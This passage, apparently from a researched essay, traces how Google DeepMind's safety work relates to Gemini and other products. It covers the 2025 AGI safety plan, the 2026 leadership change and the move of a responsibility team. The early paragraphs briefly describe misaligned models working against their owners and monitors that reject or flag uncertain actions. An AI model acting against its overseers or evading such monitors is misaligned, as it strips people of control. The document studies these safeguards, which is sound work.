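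The team's overall plan is also mainly about future AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) deals with harms large enough to damage humanity as a whole. It names four kinds of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) and concentrates on the first two. For misuse, the plan is to identify dangerous abilities early and keep them away from people who would exploit them. For misalignment, developers try to train an aligned model, and they use monitoring and access controls to limit the harm if the training fails.

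Those controls apply reliability engineering to a system that might be working against its owners. In a post published with the plan, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that a monitor that is unsure whether an action is safe should reject the action or flag it for review. DeepMind's cooling software had also discarded actions in which it had little confidence. The precaution is obvious enough that the safety team need not have borrowed it, but the resemblance shows how far DeepMind's safety and applied work now overlap.

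In 2026 Farquhar and Shah wrote that the plan's outline had hardly changed, though they expected to spend a growing share of their effort on putting research into practice. Gemini therefore seems to have changed how the team works and the order in which it takes up problems more than which problems it chooses.

### The 2026 reorganization

Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive on 5 August 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that Hassabis would become DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had worked on both WaveNet and Sparrow, took over the laboratory and reports to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini's development, longer-term AI research and the Gemini app, which by then had more than 950 million monthly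 users.

Neither man's message mentioned the safety teams. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the laboratory was losing some of its independence from the rest of Google. This loss could expose safety researchers to more commercial pressure, but the engineers were talking about the whole laboratory and gave no example involving safety.

DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in late August that Google would move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its lobbying and public policy division. The team checks whether Gemini could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported that team members feared losing their independence and their access to Gemini's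 developers. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

Helen King, the vice president in charge of the team, said that its work, computing resources, headcount and access to DeepMind would stay the same, according to the Russian-language report *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026). If she is right, the move changes little more than the reporting line. But Google said it moved its Responsible AI teams in 2024 so that they would be close to where the models are built, and the staff's worry follows from the same reasoning. It is too early to know who is right. Shah's AGI team is separate, and neither reorganization is known to have changed its work.

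### The same evidence in both periods

The kinds of evidence that could link the early safety papers to applied work can also be checked for the chatbot years.

| Evidence | Technical safety team, 2016–2018 | AGI team, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the problems | Earlier theory and outside institutes | Mostly arguments about future AI, plus misuse of current models |
| Where researchers tested ideas | Small simulated worlds, Atari games, simulated robots | Often Gemini, including situations from real use |
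| People thanked | Nobody known from the cooling or WaveNet teams | Fifteen people who worked on live Gemini services |
| Researchers' own account | Their work complements research on current systems | They once avoided Gemini's priorities and now put work into production |

When a product influenced the safety team's work, signs of it appeared in the experiments, the acknowledgments and the researchers' own descriptions. This makes the lack of such signs before 2019 somewhat more informative. A safety team can also work alongside a very large product and take most of its problems from elsewhere, as the AGI team did in Gemini's first years.

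The comparison has serious limits because much else changed along with the products. The agents of 2017 could not hold a conversation, so researchers could not have studied whether they gave bad medical advice or wrote down their reasoning honestly. DeepMind's safety team might have studied Gemini even if Google had never released it, much as DeepMind studied Sparrow without releasing it.

The staff also changed. Dragan arrived from Berkeley, other researchers came from Google, and Geoffrey Irving, the last-named author on the Sparrow paper, had joined the British government's AI Safety Institute by February 2024, according to UKTN (2024). Outside pressure had grown too. UKTN described regulation and AI safety as questions that technology companies could no longer escape, whereas companies could largely avoid them when Leike was building gridworlds.

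The evidence for 2016 to 2018 is also weaker. It comes mainly from research papers and scattered interviews, whereas Shah and his colleagues now publish long accounts of what their team does and why it changed course. Applied work could have influenced the safety team in those earlier years without being recorded, because nobody wrote a similar account.
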